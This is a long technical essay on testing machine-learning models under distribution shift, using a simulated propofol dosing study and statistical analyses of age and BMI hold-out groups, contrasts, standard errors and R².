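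2. Each patient has a list of candidate doses. Under 55, these run from 1.5 to 2.5 mg per kilogram of body weight in steps of 0.1. From 55, they run from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/kg.
3. For each candidate, the simulated patient receives 30 mg every 10 seconds until the full dose is in. The Eleveld model then gives the concentrations over 210 seconds.
4. The candidate whose peak effect-site concentration comes closest to the target counts as the best dose, provided that the plasma concentration stays below 25 micrograms per millilitre.
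5. The learned models train on simulated concentration curves from patients within both limits, in windows of 40 seconds.
6. For each test patient, every model predicts the curves for all the candidates, and the same rules select a dose. The error is the difference between this dose and the best dose, as a percentage of the best dose.

Meir and colleagues repeated the training and testing 20 times. They scored the models on the in-distribution group, the union group (over 60 or with a BMI over 30) and the doubly shifted group (both).

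One worked example in the paper is a 68-year-old woman who weighs 65 kg and has a BMI of 26.2. Her best dose is 1.3 mg/kg, or 84 mg, which takes three injections. The example lists her target as 2.5, but the formula, which has a slope of 0.04, gives 2.0 for her age. A slope of 0.03 would give 2.5. The difference matters because lower targets push the best dose towards the bottom of the list.

The candidate doses resemble official advice but do not match it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for propofol recommends 2 to 2.5 mg/kg for most healthy adults under 65, and 1 to 1.5 mg/kg for elderly, debilitated or seriously ill patients. The experiment switches to the lower range at 55, so the training population includes some people aged 55 to 60 with the older group's candidate doses.

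### The three competing models

The Schnider model is the first competitor. It stays as published, without any training on the new data.

The second is a neural differential equation, in which a neural network takes the current state and outputs its rate of change, and a numerical solver adds up the changes to produce a curve. Meir and colleagues used one network for the plasma concentration and one for the effect site. Neither contains any pharmacological equation, so the networks must learn from the simulated curves how propofol spreads, how the body removes it and how both depend on the patient.

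The hybrid starts from the Schnider equations and adds networks that correct them:

rate of change of A1 = Schnider rate + correction + second correction × u

rate of change of Ce = Schnider rate × learned factor + correction

The equations for muscle and fat stay as they are. The second correction to A1 applies only while the patient is receiving an injection, which separates errors about the effect of the dose from other errors. During training, the Schnider part stays fixed and only the corrections change. Otherwise, the trained model can end up relying entirely on the networks instead of combining them with the equations.

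### Which model was best in each group

Meir and colleagues present the errors as a graph and describe the ranking in words.

| Test group | Smallest error | Middle | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Neural network | Hybrid | Schnider |
| Union | Hybrid | Neural network | Schnider |
| Doubly shifted | Hybrid | Schnider | Neural network |

The first row shows a small drawback of the hybrid's corrections. Where training data are plentiful, a network without fixed equations can fit the simulated body more closely. In the other rows, the fixed equations help.

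In the last row, equations from 24 volunteers performed better than a network trained on thousands of simulated patients. The network dropped in rank relative to the Schnider model only in the doubly shifted group. But the union group includes the doubly shifted patients, so we cannot tell from the ranking whether the network's difficulties came from age, BMI or only the combination of the two.

The main text and the graph describe the score as a mean percentage error, but the appendix calls it a median. The two can differ greatly when the doses come from a short list. For example, if 60 of 100 patients get exactly the best dose and the other 40 get one that is 50% too high, the mean error is 20% and the median is zero. The mean is more likely, since it appears both in the definition and with the results. The error bars are standard errors over the 20 repetitions, so they measure how much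 the score varies with retraining rather than with the choice of patients.

### The models did not start from the same data

The Schnider model's data already included older people. *A Bodyweight-Dependent Allometric Exponent for Scaling Clearance Across the Human Life-Span* gives the volunteers' median age as 53. A 70-year-old with a BMI of 35 therefore exceeds the neural network's limits for both age and BMI, but exceeds the range of the Schnider data only in BMI, and not by much, since the volunteers' highest BMI was close to 32.

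The Schnider data cover large people, but not short people of the same weight. The heaviest volunteer weighed 123 kg. At that weight, a BMI of 32 requires a height of 1.96 m, which was the height of the tallest volunteer. Weight alone may therefore wrongly suggest that the data included obese people with a wide range of builds.

The hybrid contains the Schnider equations and so benefits indirectly from the older volunteers' data. Its advantage over the network in the shifted groups may come from better extrapolation, this extra information about older people, or both. A more controlled experiment would refit the numbers in the Schnider equations using only patients within both limits. If the hybrid kept its advantage, the form of the equations would be the likely reason.

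That form gives the hybrid a second advantage, because the Eleveld model, which simulates the outcomes, also has three compartments and an effect site. The hybrid therefore starts with the correct structure and mainly has to correct its numbers. It tracks the drug in muscle and fat, while the neural network works only with the plasma and effect-site concentrations. After an injection, how much propofol returns from muscle to blood depends on how much the muscle already contains, and the network has to infer that amount from time and the two concentrations.

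The hybrid is still a reasonable design, because doctors often have partly correct equations. But such equations probably help less with real patients than in the simulation, because the three compartments only approximate a real body.

### The candidate doses put the groups on different scales

A percentage error of 10% means something different in each group, because older patients have fewer and lower candidate doses. One way to show this is to calculate how well a model would do with no information about the patient. Meir and colleagues do not report this baseline, but it can be calculated from the two lists of doses.

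If a model picks a candidate dose at random, and every candidate is equally likely to be the best dose, its average error is 18.8% for people under 55 and 15.9% for people aged 55 and over. These figures average the error over every possible best dose, of which there are 11 for the younger group and six for the older group. In the younger group, for example, the random choice is on average 0.5 mg/kg too high if the best dose is 1.5 mg/kg, an error of 33%, and 0.5 mg/kg too low if the best dose is 2.5 mg/kg, an error of 20%.

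| | Under 55 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidate doses | 11 | 6 |
| Average error of a random choice | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Average error of always taking the lowest dose | 23.0% | 18.5% |
| Error of a dose one step (0.1 mg/kg) away | 4.0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 10% |

Everyone in the doubly shifted group is over 60, so its random baseline is 15.9%. The in-distribution group includes both age ranges, so its baseline lies between the values for the two age ranges. A model with a 10% error in both groups would therefore be closer to random guessing in the doubly shifted group.

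The score distorts small errors in the opposite direction. A model that always misses the best dose by one step scores worse on older patients, even though it misses by the same amount per kilogram. So dividing each score by the random baseline would not fully solve the problem. A clearer report would give, for each list, how often each model finds the best dose and how many steps it misses by.

All three models select from the same lists within a group, so the difference in scale alone cannot change their ranking there. It does affect how much a model's error appears to grow from one group to the next.

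### The lowest dose may flatter the Schnider model

The lists of candidate doses can also affect the ranking, because they exclude doses outside their range. Absalom and colleagues report that a pump using the Schnider model gives a 70 kg patient a first dose of 77 mg, or 1.1 mg/kg, to reach an effect-site target of 4. This is less than the lowest candidate dose for patients under 55. The experiment's target is below 4 for anyone over 18, and at age 40 it is 3.12. Concentrations in these equations are nearly proportional to the dose, so the Schnider model would need about 60 mg, or 0.86 mg/kg, to reach that target.

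At age 55, the target is 2.52 and the dose is about 49 mg, or 0.7 mg/kg, again below the lowest candidate. So if Meir and colleagues used the usual value of ke0, the Schnider model probably leads to the lowest candidate dose for most patients. It would act much like a fixed rule of 1.5 mg/kg under age 55 and 1.0 mg/kg from 55.

Under the same assumption about best doses as before, this rule has an average error of 23.0% in younger patients and 18.5% in older ones. Its score would improve in the doubly shifted group simply because everyone there is on the shorter list. The lowest candidate may also be the best dose for many older patients. The 68-year-old woman needs 1.3 mg/kg to reach a target of 2.5, so she would need about 1.04 mg/kg to reach the formula's target of 2.0. Her best candidate would then be 1.0 mg/kg, the same dose as under the fixed rule.

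This is another possible explanation for the last row of the ranking. The Schnider model may beat the network in the doubly shifted group because the lowest dose on the list happens to suit that group, rather than because its equations extrapolate well. The flaw in the James formula could also go unnoticed, since a faster removal rate raises the model's calculated dose but may not raise it above the lowest dose on the list. Meir and colleagues could check this by counting how often each model selects that dose.

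The low doses partly reflect a difference in scale between the models. *Schnider and Eleveld Models for Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion Anesthesia* compared pumps using each model in 78 women having breast surgery. The women stopped responding at a median effect-site concentration of 1.7 according to the Eleveld model and 3.6 according to the Schnider model. An anaesthetist who switches models therefore also has to change the target. The dosing experiment uses the same target for both models, so the Schnider model can score badly even on patients like the volunteers it was built from.

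### Heavier patients also receive larger doses

Because the doses are per kilogram, splitting patients by BMI also changes their treatment, as Meir and colleagues acknowledge. A 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg has candidate doses from 105 to 175 mg. At 110 kg the range is 165 to 275 mg, and giving the dose takes longer because each injection contains at most 30 mg. The neural network then has to predict concentrations after treatments that are rare in its training data. In their other experiment, on a simulated pendulum, the researchers shifted only the treatment.

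Candidate doses are lower for older patients. At 65, the 110 kg patient has candidate doses from 110 to 165 mg, almost the same range as the 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg. The largest doses therefore occur in younger heavy patients, who belong to the union group but not to the doubly shifted group. In the doubly shifted group, the total doses are often ordinary, but the combination of age, weight and height is new. Unusually large doses are therefore less likely to explain the network's poor result there. They may well contribute to its errors in the union group, but the published scores cannot separate the two effects.

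### A simulated body has no unknown physiology

The Eleveld model generates every outcome, so two patients with the same recorded characteristics respond identically, and the same equations apply on both sides of each age or body mass index limit. A real older patient may have heart failure, poor kidney function or a brain that is more sensitive to the drug, but the simulation includes such differences only as far as the Eleveld model captures them through age, sex, height, weight and opioid treatment.

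Opioids are one example of a factor whose effect the simulation can miss. According to the FDA label, opioid treatment before anaesthesia may change the dose of propofol a patient needs. Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues (2026), in a review of propofol infusion with fewer or no opioids, explain that the opioid setting in the Eleveld model has little influence on the first dose. The setting changes how propofol leaves the blood later on, but not V1 or the patient's sensitivity. The experiment also sets the target by age alone, so the simulated patients need nearly the same first dose with or without an opioid.

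Tests on real patients suggest that the Eleveld model is itself less accurate for older people, one of the held-out groups. Chatzistavridis and colleagues describe a study by Vellinga and colleagues that compared the model's predictions with measured blood concentrations in 25 children, 25 adults, 25 older people and 25 obese adults. The systematic error was −27% in older people and within 20% in the other three groups. They also cite a 2025 review in which the Schnider model had less systematic error than the Eleveld model in older patients. *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol*, a systematic review, lists a comparison in 50 patients that did not find the Eleveld model better at predicting plasma concentrations.

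The experiment counts every departure from the Eleveld model as an error, so the Schnider model is marked down wherever the two differ, even if it is closer to reality for some older patients. The neural network and the hybrid both learn to imitate the Eleveld model, so their scores measure how well the imitation extends to older and heavier people. This is a legitimate test of extrapolation, and the correct answer is known for every candidate dose, which would be impossible with real patients. How accurately the hybrid would dose real people over 60 is still unknown. Even the study by Vellinga and colleagues, which had separate groups of older and obese adults, had no group selected for being both.

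## What does the doubly shifted group add, and how many people does it need?

A model that errs on older patients and on heavier patients will often err on patients who are both. Testing these patients as their own group shows whether the two errors add up, or whether high age and high BMI together cause an error that neither causes alone. This is hard to measure precisely, because the doubly shifted group is often the smallest of the four.

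### The two-by-two contrast

The four test groups form a two-by-two table.

| | BMI up to 30 | BMI over 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Age up to 60 | In-distribution | BMI only |
| Age over 60 | Age only | Doubly shifted |

The contrast combines their errors into one number:

contrast = doubly shifted error − age-only error − BMI-only error + in-distribution error

The age-only error minus the in-distribution error is the extra error that comes with high age among people under the BMI limit. The doubly shifted error minus the BMI-only error is the same quantity among people over the limit. The contrast is the difference between these two quantities, so it is zero if high age adds the same error at any BMI. A nonzero contrast points to an interaction, meaning that the effect of one covariate depends on the value of another.

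Calculating the contrast requires all four errors. The propofol experiment has no published scores for the two singly shifted groups, so nobody can calculate its contrast from the paper.

### Why squared errors mislead

A signed error is the true value minus the prediction, so it is positive when the prediction is too low. Suppose a model has no bias in the in-distribution group, a bias of 2 in older people and a bias of 3 in heavier people, and suppose these biases add. The upper half of the table below shows the result, and the lower half shows the result when the bias in heavier people is −3 instead.

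| | In-distribution | Age only | BMI only | Doubly shifted | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error, biases 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 12 |
| Signed error, biases 2 and −3 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0 | 4 | 9 | 1 | −12 |

There is no interaction in either case, but the squared errors give contrasts of 12 and −12. If the biases are a and b, the squared error of their sum is (a + b)², and subtracting a² and b² leaves 2ab. Two biases in the same direction therefore appear to reinforce each other. In the second case, where the biases have opposite signs, the doubly shifted group has a smaller error than either singly shifted group, although the model handles neither covariate correctly. The same happens with absolute errors, which give a contrast of 1 − 2 − 3 = −4 in that case.

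The contrast of the average signed errors is zero in both cases. But large errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so it makes sense to publish both squared or absolute errors, to show how large the errors are, and signed errors, to show whether they add.

The answer also depends on the scale. Suppose high age lowers the right dose by 20% and high BMI lowers it by 10%, whatever the value of the other covariate. If the right dose is 2.0 mg/kg for people with neither, it is 1.6 mg/kg with high age alone, 1.8 mg/kg with high BMI alone and 1.44 mg/kg with both. The contrast of these doses is 0.04 mg/kg, but the contrast of their logarithms is zero. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

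### An interaction that the single shifts miss

Let x1 and x2 be age and BMI, measured in standard deviations from their averages in the training population, and let them be independent there. Suppose the true outcome is

y = x1 + x2 + 0.2 × x1 × x2

A linear model can't represent the product x1 × x2. With enough training data it learns y = x1 + x2, because the product averages zero and is uncorrelated with either covariate. Its signed error is then 0.2 × x1 × x2. This error is 0 for a person who is 2 standard deviations above average in age or BMI and average in the other, and 0.8 for a person who is 2 standard deviations above average in both.

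The same holds for whole groups. If age and BMI are independent, people in the age-only group have the same average BMI as the training population, so their average signed error is zero however old they are. The average signed error in the BMI-only group is also zero. Only the doubly shifted group's average reveals the interaction.

Some evidence of the interaction is lost in the averages, however. In the age-only group, the error is 0.4 for a person at (2, 1) and −0.4 for a person at (2, −1). Plotting signed error against BMI within this group would reveal the interaction, as would carefully examining the training data, where the error is 0.2 at (1, 1) and −0.2 at (−1, 1). The doubly shifted group is needed when the interaction starts only beyond both limits, because no other group then contains evidence of it.

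Correlation between age and BMI can produce a contrast even when the two don't interact. In the normal model from the discussion of test groups, with a correlation of 0.3, the average age is 71.4 in the doubly shifted group, 69.2 in the age-only group, 46.5 in the BMI-only group and 42.8 in the in-distribution group. The contrast of these ages, calculated before rounding, is −1.7 years. If the signed error rose by half a percentage point per year of age at every BMI, the contrast of the errors would be about −0.8 points. Publishing the contrasts of average age and BMI next to the contrast of the errors would show readers how much contrast to expect from the correlation alone.

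### Interactions in the model and in the outcome

A contrast can come from the patients or from the model:

contrast of signed errors = contrast of true outcomes − contrast of predictions

In the linear example, the outcome has an interaction that the model lacks. In a region where it had no training data, a flexible network may instead predict an interaction that the outcome does not have. A contrast near zero can mean that neither the outcome nor the model has an interaction, or that the model has learned the correct one.

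Researchers can check the model itself for interactions without any outcome data. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) proposes plotting one curve per person, showing how the prediction changes as one covariate varies and the person's other inputs stay fixed. If the model adds the effect of age to the effects of everything else, the curves for age all have the same shape and differ only in height. If their shapes differ, the model includes an interaction between age and at least one other input.

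An average curve can hide this. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one input lowered the outcome in half and raised it equally strongly in the other half, depending on a second input. The average curve of a fitted decision-tree model was nearly flat, wrongly suggesting that the first input had no effect. Curves that are parallel over part of the range can also diverge elsewhere. In a model of Boston house prices, the curves for the age of the buildings were flat up to about 60 on the dataset's scale, then rose for some districts and fell for others.

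### When two separate effects are enough

A model can predict correctly for a combination it has never seen if the outcome is additive, which means that it has the form

outcome = g(age) + h(BMI)

for some functions g and h, which need not be straight lines. Suppose the right dose averages 2.0 mg/kg for people within both limits, 1.5 for the age-only group and 1.8 for the BMI-only group. Under additivity, the average for the doubly shifted group must be 1.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 1.3. The contrast of the true doses measures how far reality departs from this sum.

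*Compositional Risk Minimization* gives a rule for covariates divided into bands. Two training groups are linked if they share an age band or a BMI band. If the links connect all the training groups, an additive function's values for those groups determine its value for every combination of their bands. In a combination hold-out, the group within both limits links the two singly shifted groups, so the values for these three groups determine the value for the doubly shifted group.

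The rule fails if the training data contain only young people without obesity and old people with obesity. Adding 1 to the effect of being young and subtracting 1 from the effect of not being obese would then leave the predictions for both groups unchanged, but raise the prediction for young people with obesity by 1.

For continuous covariates, Dong and Ma (2022) proved in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that additive models can extrapolate to a new joint distribution if each covariate's own distribution changes little and the covariance of the features is well-conditioned. The second condition means, roughly, that no features are nearly redundant. If age and BMI rose almost exactly together in the training data, no method could tell their effects apart. Dong and Ma also point out that without assumptions about the shift, even a two-layer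 neural network has no guarantee outside the support of its training data.

Some models add the separate effects even when this is incorrect. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* analyses kernel models, which predict from a new case's similarity to the training cases.

This 2024 analysis shows that such a model can store a separate correction for a pair of values that occurred together in training. If the model represents each component separately, its prediction for a new pair is only the sum of the two effects. The model's contrast of predictions then omits any interaction specific to the new pair, and the doubly shifted group shows how much error that omission causes.

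### Interactions that three groups can reveal

Structures other than additivity also allow a prediction for the fourth group. For example, if the outcome is a function of age multiplied by a function of BMI, the doses above give 1.5 × 1.8 / 2.0 = 1.35, compared with 1.3 under addition. The two predictions differ more when the effects are larger. Averages of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.2 would give 0.2 under addition and 0.6 under multiplication, and the three averages alone are not enough to determine which is right.

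*Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) studies outcomes that are sums of such products, which include both rules as special cases. The training data cover three blocks of a two-by-two table, and the fourth appears only in the test. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) defines its test distributions in much the same way. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a model can recover the fourth block if several conditions hold. The most important here is that every pattern that matters in the fourth block also occurs in the block within both limits. An interaction that starts only beyond both limits violates this condition.

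Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, start from even less. In their training data only one covariate at a time departs from its baseline, as when a laboratory tests each drug alone and then wants to predict the effects of drug pairs. They call the additive case "straightforward". To learn interactions, they assume that random variation enters before a nonlinear function acts:

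outcome = additive part + g(weighted sum of covariates + random variation)

The random variation pushes some cases further along the curve g than their covariates alone would, so the spread of outcomes in the single-drug data gives information about parts of the curve that drug pairs reach. The method needs further assumptions, for example that the outcome always rises with the random variation.

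Their tests on two collections of cancer drug experiments show that additivity is sometimes a good assumption and sometimes a poor one. The table gives mean squared errors on drug pairs, with outcomes divided by their standard deviation in the training data.

| | O'Neil collection | ALMANAC collection |
|---|---|---|
| Additive neural network | 1.675 | 0.731 |
| Method with interactions | 1.045 | 0.820 |
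| Ordinary neural network | 2.519 | 0.807 |

### Why these results need a combination hold-out

All of these guarantees require training data across each covariate's full range, which a combination hold-out provides but a hard split on both covariates removes. After a hard split, the model has no data on g(age) beyond 60 or h(BMI) beyond 30, so even a perfectly additive outcome does not help it predict the doubly shifted group.

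A poor score in the doubly shifted group can therefore have different causes in the two designs. After a combination hold-out, it suggests that the model failed to combine effects it had the data to learn, or that age and BMI interact in their effect on the outcome. After a hard split, the model may also have extrapolated badly on age, BMI or both. The contrast still shows whether these errors are additive, but a contrast of zero is not evidence that the model extrapolates well.

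Having the necessary data doesn't guarantee success either. *Compositional Risk Minimization* reports tests on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, leaving each of the four combinations of bird and background out of training in turn. With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group averaged 43.0%, compared with 62.3% when no group was missing. In a task about the logical relation between two sentences, with groups also defined by whether negation words were present, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.0% to 7.5%. A method that learns an additive score for each property and corrects for the missing group reached 78.7% on the birds and 58.7% on the sentences. Much of the loss therefore came from how the models learned rather than from a lack of information.

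### The standard error of the contrast

The four groups contain different people, so the uncertainties of their average errors combine by the usual rule for independent averages. If s is the standard deviation of individual errors in a group and n is the number of test people in it, then

standard error of the contrast = √( sum of s² / n over the four groups )

Suppose signed dose errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in every group. The table compares 10,000 records with 500 for the hospital from the discussion of test groups, where age and BMI are independent and 20% of the people within both limits go into the test set.

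| | 10,000 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly shifted | 1,050 people | 52 people |
| Age only | 1,950 people | 98 people |
| BMI only | 2,450 people | 123 people |
| In-distribution test group | 910 people | 45 people |
| Standard error, doubly shifted average | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error, contrast | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 95% margin, contrast | ±2.1 points | ±9.6 points |

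With 500 records, a measured contrast of 8 points is compatible with no interaction. A conventional 5% significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a contrast if its true size is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 3.1 points with 10,000 records and 13.7 points with 500. Detecting a contrast of 5 points with the same probability requires about 3,700 records, including 390 doubly shifted people, and detecting one of 2 points requires about 23,300, including 2,450. A negative correlation between age and BMI makes the doubly shifted group smaller and raises these totals.

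With 10,000 records, the in-distribution test group contributes more to the uncertainty than the doubly shifted group does, because it has only 910 people. Doubling the in-distribution group would cut the standard error from 1.09 to 0.98 points but leave 910 fewer patients for training. A combination hold-out increases the standard error because most of the singly shifted people go into training. If only 20% of them remain for testing, the error rises to 1.6 points.

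### Variation over patients and over retrainings

Neural networks start from random settings, so training the same network twice gives two slightly different models. Researchers often repeat the training and publish the spread of the scores, as in the propofol experiment, but that spread doesn't include the variation across test patients.

If every retrained model faces the same n patients, the uncertainty of the average score over R retrainings is approximately

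standard error = √( patient variance / n + retraining variance / R )

If the average error for the 52 doubly shifted patients above varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of 3 points, then after 20 retrainings the retraining part of the uncertainty is 3 / √20, or 0.7 points. The patient part is still 2.8 points, and the two combine in quadrature to give 2.9. An error bar based only on the retrainings would be about four times too short, and more retraining would shrink it further without adding any information about patients.

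The right error bar depends on the question. For one finished model that a hospital plans to use, only the variation over patients matters. For a claim that one training method beats another, variation over patients and variation over retrainings both matter, and it helps to calculate the difference between the methods for each patient before averaging. Šola and colleagues calculated their error bars from 10 training runs, so the bars reflect only the variation over retrainings.

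The number of measurements can also overstate the number of independent cases. The O'Neil test set has 358,560 measurements, but they cover only 583 drug pairs in 39 cell lines. Hospital data have the same problem when a few patients supply many records each. In that case, n should be the number of patients.

### The worst of many small groups

Researchers sometimes divide people into many age and BMI groups and report the worst score, instead of testing four groups chosen in advance. This exaggerates the problem, because the worst score is usually partly due to chance.

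*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) simulated this effect. One scenario has 5,000 people in 100 groups of 50, and a model that is correct 80% of the time in every group. By the binomial distribution, the worst group will score about 65% on average and the best about 93%, a gap of 28 points where the true gap is zero. In another simulation, Lum and colleagues divided about 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. They examined six summaries of the differences between groups. All six came out too high, and the excess grew with the number of groups.

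They recommend the variance of the scores between groups as a summary, because it has a simple correction:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error of the groups

In the scenario with 100 equal groups, the observed variance averages 0.0032 and so does the squared standard error, which correctly leaves zero.

The bootstrap, a common method for calculating confidence intervals, draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the result each time, which adds more random variation. In this scenario, 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance contained the true value in none of 1,000 simulations. After a second correction for the resampling, 99.7% of the intervals contained it. The two-by-two contrast only adds and subtracts averages, so it does not have this upward bias as long as researchers fix the groups in advance.

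The corrections can change a conclusion in real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and compared eight age bands. The band from 85 to 95 held only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The share of high earners that the model identified seemed to differ clearly between age bands before the corrections, but after them the data were compatible with no difference.

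### Borrowing information from larger groups

A model of the errors can make estimates for a small group more precise by using the other groups. A simple version starts from an assumption about how large contrasts usually are. Suppose they typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that a hospital with 500 records measures a contrast of 8 points. The standard error is 4.9, so the best combined estimate is

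8 × 3² / (3² + 4.9²) = 2.2 points

With 10,000 records and a standard error of 1.1, the same measurement would give 7.1 points. The assumption matters a great deal only when data are scarce.

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, use synthetic patients instead. They train a generative model, which learns to produce realistic artificial records, on the real test set. They then generate many records for the small group and measure the prediction model's errors on those. Repeating this with several generative models gives an interval for the result. In their experiments, the method estimated performance in small groups more accurately than the real test data alone.

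The synthetic records contain no new observations. The gain comes from patterns that the generative model learns from the whole test set and applies to the small group, and van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect generative model adds its own errors. This is a particular concern for the doubly shifted group, because a generative model with only 52 such people to learn from may fill in the rest by combining what it learned from older people and from heavier people. If it combines the two additively, the synthetic patients will show little or no interaction, even if real patients have one. Synthetic data may therefore give a steadier estimate of the group's average error, but they are weak evidence about the contrast unless the real group is large enough to check them.

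## Why might a model score worse on a held-out group?

A model may score worse on a held-out group because its training data excluded the group. The group may also be harder for any model to predict, or the score may depend on how much people in the group differ from each other. Measuring the gap in scores more precisely does not separate these explanations. To find out how much of the gap comes from exclusion, researchers need to compare the model with a second one whose training data included the group.

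### Four possible causes

The model may have to extrapolate to inputs that never occurred in training. Suppose the right dose of an anaesthetic, in mg/kg, is 2.2 − 0.0002 × age², and researchers fit a straight line to people spread evenly over the ages 20 to 60. The line is within 0.06 mg/kg of the right dose throughout that range. At age 80, the line predicts 1.21 mg/kg, but the right dose is 0.92 mg/kg.

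The relationship between inputs and outcome may also differ in the held-out group. Suppose a model receives weight and sex but not age, and people over 60 need 20% less of the drug than younger people of the same weight and sex. A 70-year-old man who weighs 70 kg has inputs that were common in training, but the model predicts a younger man's dose, which is 25% too high for him.

Outcomes can be noisier in one group than in another. Two 30-year-olds with identical inputs may need doses of 95 and 105 mg, while two 75-year-olds with identical inputs need 80 and 120 mg because one of them has a heart condition that is not among the inputs. The best single prediction for either pair is 100 mg, which is off by 5 mg for each younger person and 20 mg for each older one. Training on more older people cannot reduce that 20 mg error.

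Finally, some scores change with the spread of the group. R-squared compares a model's errors with the variation in the outcome:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the outcome in the test group)

Suppose a model's root-mean-square error is 10 mg at every age. If the right doses have a standard deviation of 25 mg among younger people and 12 mg among older people, R² is 0.84 in the younger group and 0.31 in the older one.

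### The cost of exclusion

The cost of exclusion is the part of a group's error that comes from leaving the group out of training:

cost of exclusion = error on the group when training left it out − error on the group when training included it

Suppose a model has an error of 10 on the in-distribution group and 16 on the held-out group. A second model, whose training included other people from the held-out group, has an error of 15 on the same test people. Excluding the group from training therefore added 16 − 15 = 1 point of error. The other 5 points of the 6-point gap remain when training includes the group, so exclusion did not cause them. They could come from noisier outcomes, a model too simple to fit both groups, or a score that depends on how much outcomes vary within the group. The comparison between the two models also works with R², because both are tested on the same people and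 that variation affects both scores.

Extrapolation and a different relation between inputs and outcome can both lower a model's score on a group left out of its training. Training on examples from the group can help with either problem if the model's inputs distinguish the group. If the dosing model doesn't receive age, a second model trained on everyone will predict a dose between what younger and older people need, so it will do better on older people and worse on younger ones than the model trained only on younger people.

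For a fair comparison, the two training sets must be the same size. In the hospital with 10,000 records, the first model trains on 3,640 people within both limits. If researchers keep 20% of the 5,450 people beyond the limits for testing, they can add the other 4,360 to the training data. The second model would then train on 8,000 people, and its error might fall just because it has more data. To avoid this, researchers can train the second model on 3,640 people drawn at random from the 8,000, with about 1,660 within the limits and 1,980 beyond them.

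In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict from US census data whether a person has a job. When they trained it only on people aged up to 25, its accuracy in the general population was 66%. A model fitted to "more samples from all ages" reached 73%. Some of the seven-point difference may come from the additional samples rather than the additional ages.

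Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, compared training sets of equal size that differed in age. They drew two samples of 100,000 people from UK Biobank and trained models on 90,000 at a time to predict whether a participant smokes. In the young sample, 90% of people came from the youngest fifth of the participants and 10% from the oldest fifth. The old sample had the reverse proportions. Models trained on the young sample predicted smoking in the old sample less well than models trained on the old sample did. Because 10% of the young sample was old, this difference shows the effect of making a group rare in training, and excluding the group completely could lower performance further.

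### How a narrower age range changes R-squared

A model can score much worse on older people even when its training data included their age group. In *Mind the gap*, de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022) showed this with a model that estimates age from brain scans. They trained it on UK Biobank participants aged 45 to 82 and tested it repeatedly on other participants, raising the minimum age of the test set each time. The table gives their results, with the last two columns calculated from their published means and standard deviations. RMSE is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error.

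| Ages in the test set | Standard deviation of age | Average of predicted minus true age | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–82 | 7.50 | −0.05 | 5.28 | 0.50 |
| 50–82 | 7.27 | −0.32 | 5.15 | 0.50 |
| 55–82 | 6.12 | −1.96 | 5.14 | 0.30 |
| 60–82 | 4.89 | −4.01 | 6.00 | −0.50 |
| 65–82 | 3.68 | −6.42 | 7.75 | −3.43 |

An R² below zero means that predicting the group's own average age for everyone would give smaller squared errors than the model does. People in the narrower test sets differ less in age, so the same error lowers R² more. R² also falls because the model underestimates older people. It does so because brain scans give imperfect information about age and the model's predictions stay close to the average age in training, which was 64.

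As the test group is narrowed to older ages, root mean square error (RMSE) falls slightly and then rises. De Lange and colleagues explain that errors tend to be smaller in a narrower age range but grow as the test set's average age moves away from the training average. In the group aged 65 to 82, the model's growing underestimation of age outweighs the effect of the narrower range.

The model had an RMSE of 7.75 for people over 65 even though its training data included people of every age. If researchers had held that group out and found the same error, they might well have blamed the exclusion. The underestimate arises because age is the outcome, so a model that predicts something else need not have it. R² can still fall for any outcome that varies less in the held-out group.

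R² and RMSE can rank two models differently. De Lange and colleagues also trained a model on 622 people aged 18 to 87 from a Cambridge study. It had a better R² than the UK Biobank model (0.75 versus 0.53) but a worse RMSE (9.1 years versus 5.2), because the wider age range raised both numbers.

Another experiment kept the test set at ages 65 to 82 and varied the age range of the training set, always with the same number of people. RMSE fell as the training range narrowed towards the test range, but the correlation between predicted and true age hardly changed. The predictions had moved closer to the older people's average age without ranking them any better by age. The error when training includes a group therefore depends on how much of the training set that group makes up, and a paper that reports how much excluding a group raises the error should state that share.

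### A lower AUC in people with obesity

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use AUC, also called the c statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half.

AUC depends on how much risk varies within the group. Suppose a third of a population has a 10% risk, a third has a 50% risk and a third has a 90% risk, and a model predicts everyone's risk exactly. Its AUC is 0.86. In a group where half the people have an 80% risk and half have a 90% risk, equally exact predictions give an AUC of only 0.60, the highest any model could reach with the same information.

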